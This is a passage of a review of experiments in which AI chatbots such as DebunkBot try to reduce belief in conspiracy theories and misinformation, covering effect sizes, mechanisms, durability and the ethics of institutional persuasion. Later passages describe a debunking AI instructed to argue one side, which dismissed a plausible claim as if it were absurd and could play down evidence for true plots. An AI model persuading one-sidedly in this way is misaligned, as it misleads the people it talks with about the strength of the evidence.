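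The first fault is potentially the more serious. A researcher who can decide late in a study whom to exclude could, even unintentionally, exclude the people whose beliefs did not change. The notice does not allege that this happened. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the authors had reported the problems to the journal themselves a month earlier, and Costello said that no finding or conclusion would change.

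The corrected data appeared on 29 September 2026 in the study's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). After consistent screening, the first study has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, the main analysis includes the 2,044 who rated their theory both before and after the conversation. The 2024 paper gave the total as 2,190, a figure that still circulates. The correction did not change the main findings. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later and extended to theories the conversation had not covered.

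The corrected record also differs in smaller ways. The paper had said that its main calculation used robust standard errors, which estimate uncertainty while allowing for uneven scatter in the data. The original code used ordinary standard errors, and the corrected version follows the code. The choice affects how precise the estimate looks but not its size. The result on protests now comes from only one of the second study's two survey waves.

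The main finding unsurprisingly survived the correction, which left 146 fewer people in the analysis than the paper reported. If those 146 had changed their minds twice as much as everyone else, and the average fall in belief with them included was 14 points, the average without them would be about 13. Screening errors would have had to be much larger, or much more lopsided, to create the whole effect.

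A reanalysis by the original authors cannot show whether other researchers would get the same result with new participants. Retraction Watch reports that Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has reproduced the result with his students in two independent experiments. But most of the published follow-up studies come from groups that include Costello, Pennycook or Rand. Nyhan also thought journals should rerun authors' data and code before they accept a paper.

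### Theories about events still in the news

A model arguing about the Kennedy assassination can draw on sixty years of investigations, but it has far less to work with a week after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one run in the days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other in the days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within a week of the attack on Trump, half of Americans in a national survey had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it.

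The two experiments included 472 and 1,042 people with conspiratorial views of the event. One group debated those views with a version of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds. A second group read a list of 15 facts that a fact-checker had approved, and a third argued with the model about cats and dogs.

| Event | Fall in belief beyond the unrelated chat | Fall in belief beyond the fact list |
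|---|---|---|
| Attack on Trump, 2024 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Killing of Kirk, 2025 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |

The fact list achieved very little, although it was accurate and cited its sources. The model had some of the same information but could apply it to what each person had said. In the Trump conversations, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model's replies relied less on facts than they do with older theories. They more often included advice to wait for evidence, referrals to credible sources or questions about what would change the person's mind.

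Conversations that reduced suspicion did not always increase trust in the authorities. The conversations about Trump had no significant effect on trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had offered so little of one. The conversations about Kirk raised this trust compared with the unrelated chat, but not significantly compared with the fact list.

Instructing a model to argue against a plot before anyone knows what happened is uncomfortable, because investigators sometimes do find one. The model can also be badly out of date, and 34 of the conversations about Kirk included its false claim that he had not been murdered. Seven of these participants met the study's definition of a conspiracy believer, and excluding them made no real difference to the immediate results. But to a person who already suspects a cover-up, the false claim could easily look like evidence of one.

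The researchers also checked whether people's new scepticism extended to later events. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police found a second gunman on his property. Among the 270 believers who returned for another survey, the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second incident were about half as high for those who had debated the first attack as for the others.

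The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was less encouraging. Researchers asked 872 returning believers about a shooting at a church in Michigan, and those who had debated Kirk's death were no less suspicious of the shooting than the rest. They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in popular conspiracy theories in general, but that result only just reached statistical significance and lost it when the researchers adjusted for who had come back. The weaker result deserves somewhat more weight because the analyses were registered in advance for the Kirk study but not for the Trump study.

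### Antisemitic and election theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories should be among the hardest beliefs to change with facts. Theories about Jewish power are centuries old and often go with dislike of Jews, whereas a theory about a single shooting may mean little to the person who believes it. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether talking with an AI could weaken such beliefs in 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study as *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

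Participants either debated their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, talked with it about working from home, or read a short statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debate lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat, a fall of 16% from the starting level, and by 9.3 points more than the statement.

In all these experiments, participants might lower their ratings out of politeness, because after several minutes of argument they know what the researchers want to hear. The warning suggests that politeness is not the whole explanation, since people who read it also knew what the researchers wanted, yet their ratings moved much less. Politeness could still explain some of the difference, because it is harder to hold out against a patient opponent than against a one-sentence warning. Ratings taken weeks later, with no opponent present, are better evidence that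 beliefs changed.

Rabb and colleagues collected follow-up belief ratings from 896 people after about a month. Among those who had debated their theory, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight after it and 70.3 a month later. By these averages, 80% of the fall lasted. But belief also declined among people who had not debated anything, so the debate's effect shrank by more than the averages suggest. About half of the effect remained in a calculation based on how much each person's immediate change predicted their later one.

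The conversations had no significant effect on how participants as a whole felt about Jews. Among the 266 people who had viewed Jews unfavourably, they increased warmth by 7.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with the unrelated chat. A month later, a direct comparison of the groups no longer found a significant difference in warmth, though with so few people it could easily have missed one. The conversations changed the beliefs of the most antisemitic participants somewhat less than those of other participants.

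Belief in a stolen election is also tied to identity, because giving it up can feel like siding with the other party. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. One version of the AI tailored information to the participant's claim, and another also appealed to the participant's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The appeal to values had no detectable additional effect. People who had denied the result most strongly changed their views the most, which is the opposite of what Rabb and colleagues found for the most antisemitic participants.

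### Doubts about climate change

Climate scepticism is often less definite than belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, the 1,947 participants who had reservations about climate change first described their main one. The most common, that the change has natural causes, was given by only 15%. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about what climate policy would do to the economy. A model can offer evidence against the claim about natural causes, but people who feel overwhelmed may already accept the findings of climate science, and people who worry about the cost of a carbon tax may be right.

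*The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*, a paper in *Nature Climate Change*, focuses on climate sceptics and reports that conversations with ChatGPT reduced their scepticism. The effects were modest, varied from one study to the next and tended to fade with time.

*Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* reports that students who talked to ChatGPT for course credit had fewer misconceptions about flu vaccination afterward, with the average falling from 2.93 to 2.43, but their misconceptions about climate change stayed at 2.20. They started with fewer misconceptions about climate change than about flu vaccination, so ChatGPT had less to correct. Their support for climate action rose slightly. The study compared the same students before and after the conversation, so some of the change may not have come from what ChatGPT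 told them.

### Vaccines, and the competition from leaflets

Vaccine beliefs matter more than most of the others because people act on them. The best independent test of the 2024 method also involved these beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American participants with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. The 554 who remained after screening each named a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Some then debated that theory with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about the fire service.

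Belief fell by 7.9 points more in the debate group than in the control group. About 12% of those who debated the AI ended with a belief score below 50, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. The researchers calculated that nine people would have to debate the AI for one more to become a sceptic of the theory.

Another group had the same kind of debate with the same model, but believed they were writing to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Their belief fell by 13.8 points more than the control group's. Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would be more persuasive, because they thought people would find a machine more neutral and less threatening to argue with. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported no meaningful difference between the two labels for conspiracy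 theories in general. The human label's advantage may be partly an artefact, because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who saw through the deception, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade.

A health department would want to know whether a chatbot does better than its existing leaflets, which is a harder test than beating a chat about firefighters. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. The human papillomavirus (HPV) causes cervical and some throat cancers, and vaccination prevents about 90% of the cancers linked to it. Each parent had a child who was the right age for the vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not had it. On average, the parents rated their chance of getting the child vaccinated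 within a year at 27 out of 100.

One group of parents read about 600 words of their own government's material on the vaccine and had to stay on the page for at least three minutes. Two groups chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating and told to encourage vaccination. The model wrote to one of these groups in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and to the other in messages of no more than three sentences. The fourth group had neither the reading nor a chat.

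| What parents saw | Immediate rise in intention to vaccinate, compared with seeing nothing | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 0.53 standard deviations | Modest rise remained |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No difference from control |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 | No difference from control |

At first, the effects of the leaflet and the chatbot in its usual style were too similar to tell apart. Only the leaflet still had an effect six weeks later. More parents abandoned the survey during the chatbot conversations than while reading the leaflet, which is itself a drawback for anyone who wants to reach the public. No group reported more vaccinations than the control group, although 45 days may be too short to arrange one.

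These parents were not conspiracy theorists, and most of them probably had ordinary reasons for delaying the vaccine. A well-written leaflet can cover those reasons, but it can't anticipate every claim people make in support of a conspiracy theory. In the antisemitism study, people explained why they believed in the "Great Replacement", and 60% of the claims they gave were each made by only one participant.

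Hornsey, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, gave 743 vaccine sceptics either a myth-busting fact sheet or a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. Ballot and colleagues cite this experiment, and a 2026 review of conversational AI and science scepticism by Hornsey and others, as consistent with their own finding that such conversations help.

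### Why the effects differ in size

The results range from about 7 points to nearly 17. The table lists the comparisons that used the belief scale. Figures for the 2024 study come from its original analysis, before the correction.

| Experiment | Compared with | Extra fall in belief | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first study | Unrelated chat | 16.8 points | 1.15 |
| 2024, second study | Unrelated chat | 12.3 points | 0.79 |
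| Antisemitic theories | Unrelated chat | 13.1 points | 0.64 |
| Antisemitic theories | Bare warning | 9.3 points | 0.46 |
| Attack on Trump | Unrelated chat | 7.0 points | 0.38 |
| Killing of Kirk | Unrelated chat | 7.5 points | 0.37 |
| COVID-19 theories, AI label | Unrelated chat | 7.9 points | 0.63 |
| COVID-19 theories, human label | Unrelated chat | 13.8 points | 0.87 |

Cohen's d is the usual way to compare experiments that used different scales. It divides the effect by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Measured this way, even the weakest of these results compares well with those of older methods. Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 273 effects that found an average of 0.16. Many of those effects came from attempts to build general resistance to conspiracy theories. Ballot and colleagues cite an average of 0.40 for corrections of health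 misinformation.

When studies share the 0–100 scale, comparing effects in points is safer than comparing d, because researchers may divide by different measures of spread to calculate d. The conversations about Kirk and those about COVID-19 with the AI label had nearly the same effect in points, but d was almost twice as large for the COVID-19 conversations. Costello, Rabb and colleagues divided by the spread of people's beliefs before the conversation. The d from Ballot and colleagues is consistent with dividing by the spread of the changes in belief, which was much narrower because most of the control group hardly changed their beliefs.

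The drops in points vary partly because participants started with different levels of belief. The 2024 study kept only participants who rated their theory at 50 or more, and participants in the antisemitism study started at an average of 82. The studies of Trump and Kirk also included people whom the researchers' software classed as "maybe" conspiratorial. In the Trump study, this group initially rated their own view at about 48 on average, so their ratings had less room to fall.

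The size of the effect also depends on what is measured. In the 2024 study, participants rated a one-sentence version of the claim that the model had just spent eight minutes arguing against. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis by Lukasz Stasielowicz that found larger effects when the arguments addressed the specific beliefs that the questionnaire measured. Within the experiments, too, belief in other theories always changed less than belief in the one discussed. Vaccination is even further removed from the belief discussed, because a parent can accept every fact about the HPV vaccine and still not book her child's injection.

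Ballot and colleagues also argue that their effect was smaller because people defend a belief harder when it concerns their own lives. The most common topic in the 2024 study was the death of President Kennedy, with 15% of the theories, while only 8% were about health. The explanation is plausible, but two results count against it. In the 2024 study, belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by 11.8 points, close to the average for the study's second sample, and the researchers found no significant difference between topics. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, belief fell by 13.8 points among people who thought they were arguing with a human, even though the topic was just as personal for them.

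The explanation may be how people saw the AI. By the time of the COVID-19 experiment, the public had had more time to encounter chatbots that made mistakes, and participants rated the partner labelled as AI less neutral than the one labelled as human. A second model had also rewritten the replies to sound more human, which made them less polite, and people may react worse to rudeness from a machine. Tests of what causes the effect point mainly to facts, but the same facts can evidently be more or less persuasive depending on who seems to be presenting them.

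The studies' results differ most in how long the effect lasted. In the 2024 study it had not measurably faded after two months, in the antisemitism study about half of it remained after one month, and the chatbots' effect on HPV vaccination intentions was gone after 45 days. Someone who believes a second gunman shot at Kennedy may hear nothing more about the theory all year, so a doubt about it can last. Vaccines and the climate are in the news every week, and a sceptic whose friends and favourite websites share her old view will hear it again soon after the conversation ends. No experiment has yet followed such people closely enough to show whether hearing the old view again is what weakens the effect. The samples also consist of paid volunteers, few of whom are active in a conspiracy movement.

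## Why the debunking dialogues work and for whom

A debunking dialogue could change a participant's mind for several reasons. She reads a lot of information, it comes from a machine she may think is neutral, and the exchange is private and patient. At the end, she rates the same statement again. If her rating falls because of the information, a well-read friend could have the same effect. But if she believes the AI only because it seems neutral, the effect could disappear once people see chatbots as political.

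*Just the Facts*, a November 2026 paper by the three researchers behind the 2024 study, tests four explanations for why the dialogues work. One, the content explanation, is that the AI changes participants' minds by answering their own reasons with evidence and argument. Another, the source explanation, is that participants defer to the AI because they think it is better informed or less biased than a person. A third, the conversation explanation, is that the exchange itself persuades them because it is friendly and lasts long enough to wear down their objections.

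The measurement explanation is that participants' beliefs change less than their ratings do. In the original procedure, participants wrote down their evidence before giving their first rating, which might already have affected how sure they felt. The sentence they rated also often included that evidence. Someone who learned that a photograph was fake could lower her rating of a sentence that mentioned it and still believe in the conspiracy.

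### Removing one part at a time

The first of the paper's two experiments involved 1,290 American adults. One group had conversations much like those of 2024, and the researchers changed one feature of the conversation for each of seven other groups.

| Group | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Inform only | They told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
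| Short replies | They told the AI to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 points |
| Debate | They presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Open aim | They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| General sentence | They kept participants' own evidence out of the rated sentence | 13.3 points |
| Early rating | They asked for the first rating before participants listed evidence | 10.3 points |
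| No facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last change made a clear difference. The AI still told people in that group that their theory was false, which should have been enough to persuade them if participants simply deferred to it.

The same group provides good evidence that friendliness isn't the main cause. The researchers had another model rate the AI's opening messages, and the ratings for rapport-building were as high without facts as in the baseline conversations. The AI acknowledged people's feelings and, in 91% of the openings without facts, asked them to think of the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11, but belief barely changed. When the AI only informed people or kept its replies short, it was much less warm, yet belief fell at least as much as in the baseline group.

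The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, added a group who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Their belief fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 after the full debunking conversation, so drifting ratings explain little of the effect. Another group received a single message answering their reasons and could not reply, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. Subtracting the 1.4 points of drift leaves 10.4 for the single message and 13.2 for the conversation, so one message achieved about 79% of the effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). Going back and forth may add something, but most of the effect does not seem to depend on it.

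The 1.4 points also make the result without facts look even weaker. The first experiment had no group that discussed an unrelated topic, so part of the 3.8-point fall may be ordinary drift.

The other results in the table have a wide margin of error. Most of the altered groups had about 130 people. At that size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points from the baseline, which is more than half of the whole effect. If warning participants about the AI's aim really reduced the effect by 3 points, the researchers would probably have missed it. The effect is evidently still large without these features, but each may contribute a little.

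"Facts" also covers several things here, because the researchers told the AI to leave out evidence, citations and reasoning together. The AI made about 13 specific factual claims per conversation in the other groups, such as that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod to hold it out, but averaged only 0.7 in the group without facts. The number of claims does not seem to explain the effect, since the short replies contained a third fewer than the baseline and worked at least as well.

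A single relevant fact can rebut an argument. David Rand, one of the three researchers, gave an example in a Wall Street Journal interview republished by To Vima. People who think the 9/11 attacks were an inside job often point out that jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. But steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, so the towers could collapse without any steel melting.

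These results support the view that many believers have never heard a good answer to their own reasons. If beliefs survived mainly by meeting emotional needs, sympathy should have worked better than it did, and evidence worse. Emotional needs may still matter for the many participants who kept believing their theory. Some of them told the researchers that the AI's evidence was thin, and others that it was biased.

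### Who seems to be talking

Boissin and colleagues tested the source explanation by having GPT-4o argue with 955 people for two rounds, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an "expert". About half the participants defended a conspiracy theory, and the rest defended another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label made no detectable difference to either. The researchers never said that the expert was human, but 45% of the people in the "expert" group later described a human, while 21% suspected an AI.

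The result fits Imhoff's finding that conspiracy-minded people ignore a source's status, although one might expect people who distrust experts to resist a message from one. The expert label may still have put some people off earlier, since 47.5% of those assigned to the expert did not finish the study, compared with 42.7% of those assigned to the AI. Boissin says in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies, whether or not the AI* (Dolan, 2025) that the finding "does not mean that source effects never matter", and she plans to test sources that people have reason to distrust.

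Ballot and colleagues did find an advantage for the human label in their COVID-19 experiment. In their analysis, the supposed human's greater perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points between the two groups. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds may simply have rated their partner more generously. Boissin and colleagues also presented the supposed human as an authority, while Ballot and colleagues presented people without medical expertise, such as a student. People suspicious of official medicine may find it easier to concede a point to a student than to an expert or a machine, but nobody has compared all three.

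Suspicion of the AI can weaken its persuasive effect without removing it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth, with a version of ChatGPT. Some were first warned that ChatGPT's training favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their belief in the misconception fell by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, 28% less than the 1.20 drop among people who saw no warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more than the others.

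*Just the Facts* pools three experiments with 2,594 people and finds a similar result. Each additional point of trust in AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with an effect about 2.1 points larger. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than comparable people who had an unrelated chat, so facts can persuade even people who have little trust in AI.

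### From survey participants to committed communities

Nobody recruited the people in these experiments from a QAnon board or an anti-vaccine group. The argument that debunking dialogues would also work on members of such communities has four premises:

1. The participants really believe their theories.
2. They resemble members of distrustful communities.
3. Those members would enter the conversation.
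4. The change would survive their return to the group.

The argument needs all four, and they have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

### Whether the participants are real believers

Participants in the first experiment of *Just the Facts* described their theories and the evidence for them in their own words, and rated the theories at nearly 82 out of 100 on average. The researchers excluded 1,828 people who had not described a conspiracy theory and 96 more who had rated theirs below 50.

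Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks to diminish conspiracy* that someone can agree with a theory in a survey without being heavily invested in it or ever acting on it. In *Just the Facts*, about 28% of the people whose AI could use evidence (320 people) called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world. Their belief fell by 8.0 points. In the second experiment, the effect was 9.8 points for people who considered their theory this important and 14.7 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

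Some participants changed sides. Among those whose belief started above 50, 16.5% finished below 50 after the baseline conversation in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. In the second experiment, the conversation therefore led about one believer in five to think the theory more likely false than true. The Wall Street Journal introduced the Rand interview by saying that most participants in the 2024 study changed their minds, which could be true only if any drop in belief counts.

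The participants were real believers in the sense that they thought their theories were probably true and could say why, but most had not built their worldview around those theories.

### Whether they resemble members of communities

The samples differ from the American public in relevant ways. In *Just the Facts*, 56% of participants had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and they were less religious than average. They had also signed up to answer surveys for money, which people who regard universities as part of a conspiracy are presumably less likely to do.

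The best test of social pressure came in the second experiment, which asked participants whether friends and family had told them they agreed with the theory. Among the 229 people with the most agreement around them, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, compared with about 13 points for participants as a whole. The researchers found no clear sign that agreement among friends and family weakens the effect, but their estimate was imprecise. The effect on someone whose friends and family all agreed could plausibly have been anywhere from 19 points smaller to 6 points larger than the effect on someone with no such support. Having friends or relatives who agree is also different from belonging to a group that meets every day to discuss the theory.

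Participants who had already heard many counterarguments changed their beliefs as much as anyone else, but those who had found the counterarguments weak changed theirs less. This may also limit the dialogues' effect on longtime members of anti-vaccine groups, who have probably read many rebuttals and learned a reply to each.

The study by Meyer and colleagues gives more reason for doubt. In street epistemology, one person asks another how she came to a belief and how reliable her reasons are, without arguing against it. Meyer and colleagues had a chatbot do this, asking people for their reasons and then their reservations without offering any facts. Two other groups reflected without a chatbot, one on their reasons and the other on their reservations. Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them could have been due to chance.

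This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where the AI did little to lower belief without using evidence. Some of the fall in belief may be drift, because Meyer and colleagues compared people's ratings before and after the task and did not report a comparison with an unrelated chat. *Just the Facts* also includes an incidental test of reflection. People who rated their theory before writing out their evidence gave it 82.5 on average, and those who wrote first gave it 80.5. Listing one's reasons may lower belief by about 2 points, or not at all. Listing reservations may lower it more, but nobody in that experiment had to do so.

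The street epistemologist did not significantly lower belief ratings among participants with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies, and Meyer and colleagues suspect that reflection may even have strengthened some of their beliefs. The researchers had also chosen people who rated their theory between 6 and 9 out of 10, so complete believers took no part. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell even among the fifth of participants who had been most certain. Evidence might therefore persuade some people whom reflection does not, but this is a guess, because *Just the Facts* reports no results by conspiracy mentality, which is different from certainty about one theory.

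Results for the most committed believers vary between other experiments too. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the deepest beliefs in the original study weakened less than others. The ADL-published study of antisemitic theories and the one on the 2020 election had opposite results.

Ballot and colleagues' sample comes closest to a distrustful community, because everyone in it had a negative attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. The AI's effect was 7.9 points, compared with 13 points in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*. For vaccine opponents, an effect of 7 or 8 points is more realistic than the larger averages from mixed samples. Even that could be too high, because the participants were paid volunteers and the researchers admitted only people with some experience of chatbots.

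### Whether members would enter the conversation

Because participants were paid, the experiments in *Just the Facts* don't show how hard it is to get people to take part. People joined without knowing the subject, and few left once they found out. In the first experiment, only 38 of the 1,328 eligible people who reached the conversation failed to give a final rating. An unpaid user at home can close the window as soon as the AI disagrees with her.

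DebunkBot, the chatbot from the 2024 study, also ran on a public website. By January 2025 the site had drawn more than 30,000 visitors, and Dollman analysed the data they left. Most visitors looked at the site without finishing a conversation. Among those who gave their details, more had a doctorate than had only a high-school diploma. Sixty-eight per cent leaned towards the Democrats and 11.5% towards the Republicans. Many had come because of news coverage of the study, so they were mainly people who read about research.

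About a third of visitors withheld their data, and Dollman suspects these are the people researchers would most like to study. Of the visitors whose conversations Dollman could analyse, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 17% more certain and 23% unchanged. The most common pair of certainty ratings was 100 before and 100 after. We can't tell from these figures how well the chatbot works, because there was no control group, some visitors had not believed the theory to begin with, and others were evidently joking, such as those who wrote that birds aren't real.

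The site's invitation may also have discouraged believers. The site called itself a "conspiracy debunking bot" and asked visitors whether they would change their minds, which Dollman thought slightly antagonistic. Thomas Costello, the study's lead author, suggested that a version called "EagleChat" might appeal more to a certain crowd.

Low participation could matter more than a weak effect. If 2% of a community of 10,000 tried the chatbot, and the second experiment's results held for them, about 43 of those 200 people would change sides. Making the AI twice as persuasive would add another 43, while getting 10% of the community to try it would add about 170. The 2% is invented, but the real figure could easily be lower, since nobody has to take part and the group may discourage it. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, warnings about bias made people less willing to let an AI challenge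 their opinions again, and a community's leaders could issue such warnings every day.

There may be other ways to reach believers. The KFF polls found that many people who doubt vaccines already ask chatbots about their health, so an ordinary assistant could give them the relevant evidence without their visiting a debunking site. Rand suggests that people hand their phone to a relative who believes a theory so the relative can argue with DebunkBot. The team has also built versions that reply on the social network Bluesky when someone tags them under a post. The success of the single message makes these bots more promising, because one reply could achieve much of what a conversation does. But people in that experiment had first explained their reasons at length, while a Bluesky post may give the bot only a sentence or two to respond to.

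The AI's manner may affect whether people keep talking to it. Rand describes unpublished experiments in which a condescending AI was somewhat less effective than a neutral or affirming one, and the affirming AI did no better than the neutral one. When participants thought they were talking to an expert, condescension did not reduce the effect, but it made them less interested in talking. In a paid study they listened anyway, but they would have no reason to do so at home.

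### Whether the change would survive the group

*Just the Facts* took its second rating right after the conversation, so its result for people whose friends and family share the theory shows that they can change their minds in private, before talking to those friends and family again. Follow-ups in other studies found anything from no measurable fading of the effect to its complete loss, but they did not compare people who returned to a community with people who had none.

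Repetition is one reason the effects of a debunking dialogue might not last. People find a claim more believable after hearing it many times, even when they know the facts, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Someone who leaves a dialogue with new doubts about a claim but then reads it every day would be subject to this effect. She would also see new claims that the AI never discussed.

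To handle those alone, she would need to have learned something more general than the answer to one theory. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month to see whether this happens. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed some of them with a persuasive AI, and then judged new ones alone. They did 21% better while the AI was helping. By the fourth week, their unassisted performance on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start, which suggests they had come to rely on the AI.

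The study was small, and it compared people with their own earlier scores, so fatigue or boredom might explain some of the decline. Spotting an AI-generated picture is also a different skill from judging whether a conspiracy theory makes sense. In the 2024 study, debating one theory lowered belief in others, so some of the effect seems to carry over. But Rani and colleagues give no reason to think a few conversations would prepare someone to argue with a whole community.

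Researchers could test this by recruiting people through their groups and following them for several months. In some groups, chosen at random, one member would talk to the AI, and in the others several friends would. If the friends' new doubts lasted longer than the lone member's, that would mean the group weakens the effect over time. Until someone runs such a study, the existing experiments support only the narrower conclusion that an AI can weaken the beliefs of many individuals who agree to listen.

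### Persuasion on behalf of institutions

Even if the dialogues did work on committed communities, a vaccine opponent could object that institutions which failed to earn her trust are using a machine to talk her out of her distrust. Universities run the experiments, a technology company supplies the model, and many of the model's facts come from the agencies and journals she distrusts. The objection has some force, because a machine can argue with millions of people at once and has more information than any of them.

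Institutions can legitimately try to persuade people, as doctors do when they recommend a vaccine. The objection to persuasion is strongest when the person has not agreed to it, does not know who is behind it, or is told something false. Defenders of debunking dialogues can therefore reply that people consent to them, know their purpose, and get accurate information.

The case for consent is strongest with DebunkBot, because visitors choose to use it and the site explains what it does. Participants in the experiments agreed to join a study, but most did not know beforehand that an AI would try to change their beliefs. The Bluesky bots are harder to defend on grounds of consent because someone else tags them, so the person being corrected may never have asked for a reply, and other readers see the correction. A human critic can also reply publicly and uninvited, but cannot answer everyone.

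A debunking AI appears to gain little by hiding its purpose. People whom the researchers warned about that purpose lowered their belief by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the baseline group, and the difference could be due to chance. Hiding that it is an AI might help more, because in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues people changed their beliefs more when they thought they were writing to a human. But those participants had agreed in advance to join studies that involve deception, and the researchers told them the truth afterwards and let them withdraw their data. A health agency that deceived the public this way would give people a good reason to distrust it.

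The most important defense of the dialogues is their accuracy, and fact-checkers found almost nothing false in the sample of 2024 conversations they examined. But true statements can still add up to a one-sided case, and the AI had instructions to argue one side. Dollman tried the part of DebunkBot for disagreements with experts and told it that ketogenic diets might have health benefits beyond those of cutting calories. He called the claim plausible and gave it only a 55% chance of being true. The AI argued against it as though he were very confident of a ridiculous claim.

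Belief fell by 11.6 points in the group whose AI only informed them, so an assistant may not need an instruction to persuade. A better approach may be to set out the evidence and let the person judge it. This would not satisfy someone who rejects every official source, but it would remove the instruction to persuade, which is the part of the practice that most resembles propaganda.

Meyer and colleagues argue that their street epistemologist chatbot respects people's autonomy and cannot mislead them with invented facts, because it only asks questions. But reflection lowered belief in ordinary statements, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as it lowered belief in conspiracy theories. Questions alone may weaken a true belief as easily as a false one, whereas evidence gives a true belief some protection. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that whoever deploys such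 a chatbot could be mistaken or malicious.

### When the theory is true

The hardest case for all three replies is a conspiracy theory that happens to be true. Philosophers disagree about how to treat conspiracy theories in general. *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism* (Dentith and Tsapos, 2024) discusses this dispute. Generalists think it reasonable to be suspicious of conspiracy theories as a class, while particularists think each one should be judged on its own evidence.

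DebunkBot's instructions were generalist. They labeled whatever belief the visitor named "epistemically fraught" and told the model to persuade the visitor to abandon it. The model behaved more like a particularist, judging each belief on its evidence. Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind* reports that when people in the 2024 study named real plots, such as the tobacco industry's efforts to hook children, the AI confirmed them and supplied more evidence.

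It could do so because somebody had already exposed those plots. If someone had told a debunking AI before Snowden's disclosures that she suspected the government of collecting phone records in bulk, the AI could have cited the intelligence director's denial. It might also have found press reports that contradicted him, but it would have had reason to play them down because it was instructed to persuade. Her beliefs would have become less accurate, and once the documents appeared, she would have learned that the AI had argued for the side that was misleading her.

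This does not make every theory equally likely. The evidence that the Earth is round does not depend on any agency's honesty, and new documents will not overturn it. But the people with the best evidence about what officials are secretly doing now may be hiding it. An assistant can acknowledge this difference by saying how strong the evidence for a claim is and what kind of discovery would change the answer.

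Dollman proposes replacing DebunkBot with a "CalibrationBot", which would compare how confident a person is with how plausible the claim is and argue only where the two differ. Someone 90% sure the moon landing was faked would hear a strong case that it was real, while someone who gave a plausible suspicion a 40% chance might be told that this was about right. The bot would still need an estimate of how plausible each claim is, and people who distrust institutions would want to know where that estimate came from. They could check it only if the bot showed them the evidence behind it.

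## Experiments in which AI argues for a conspiracy theory

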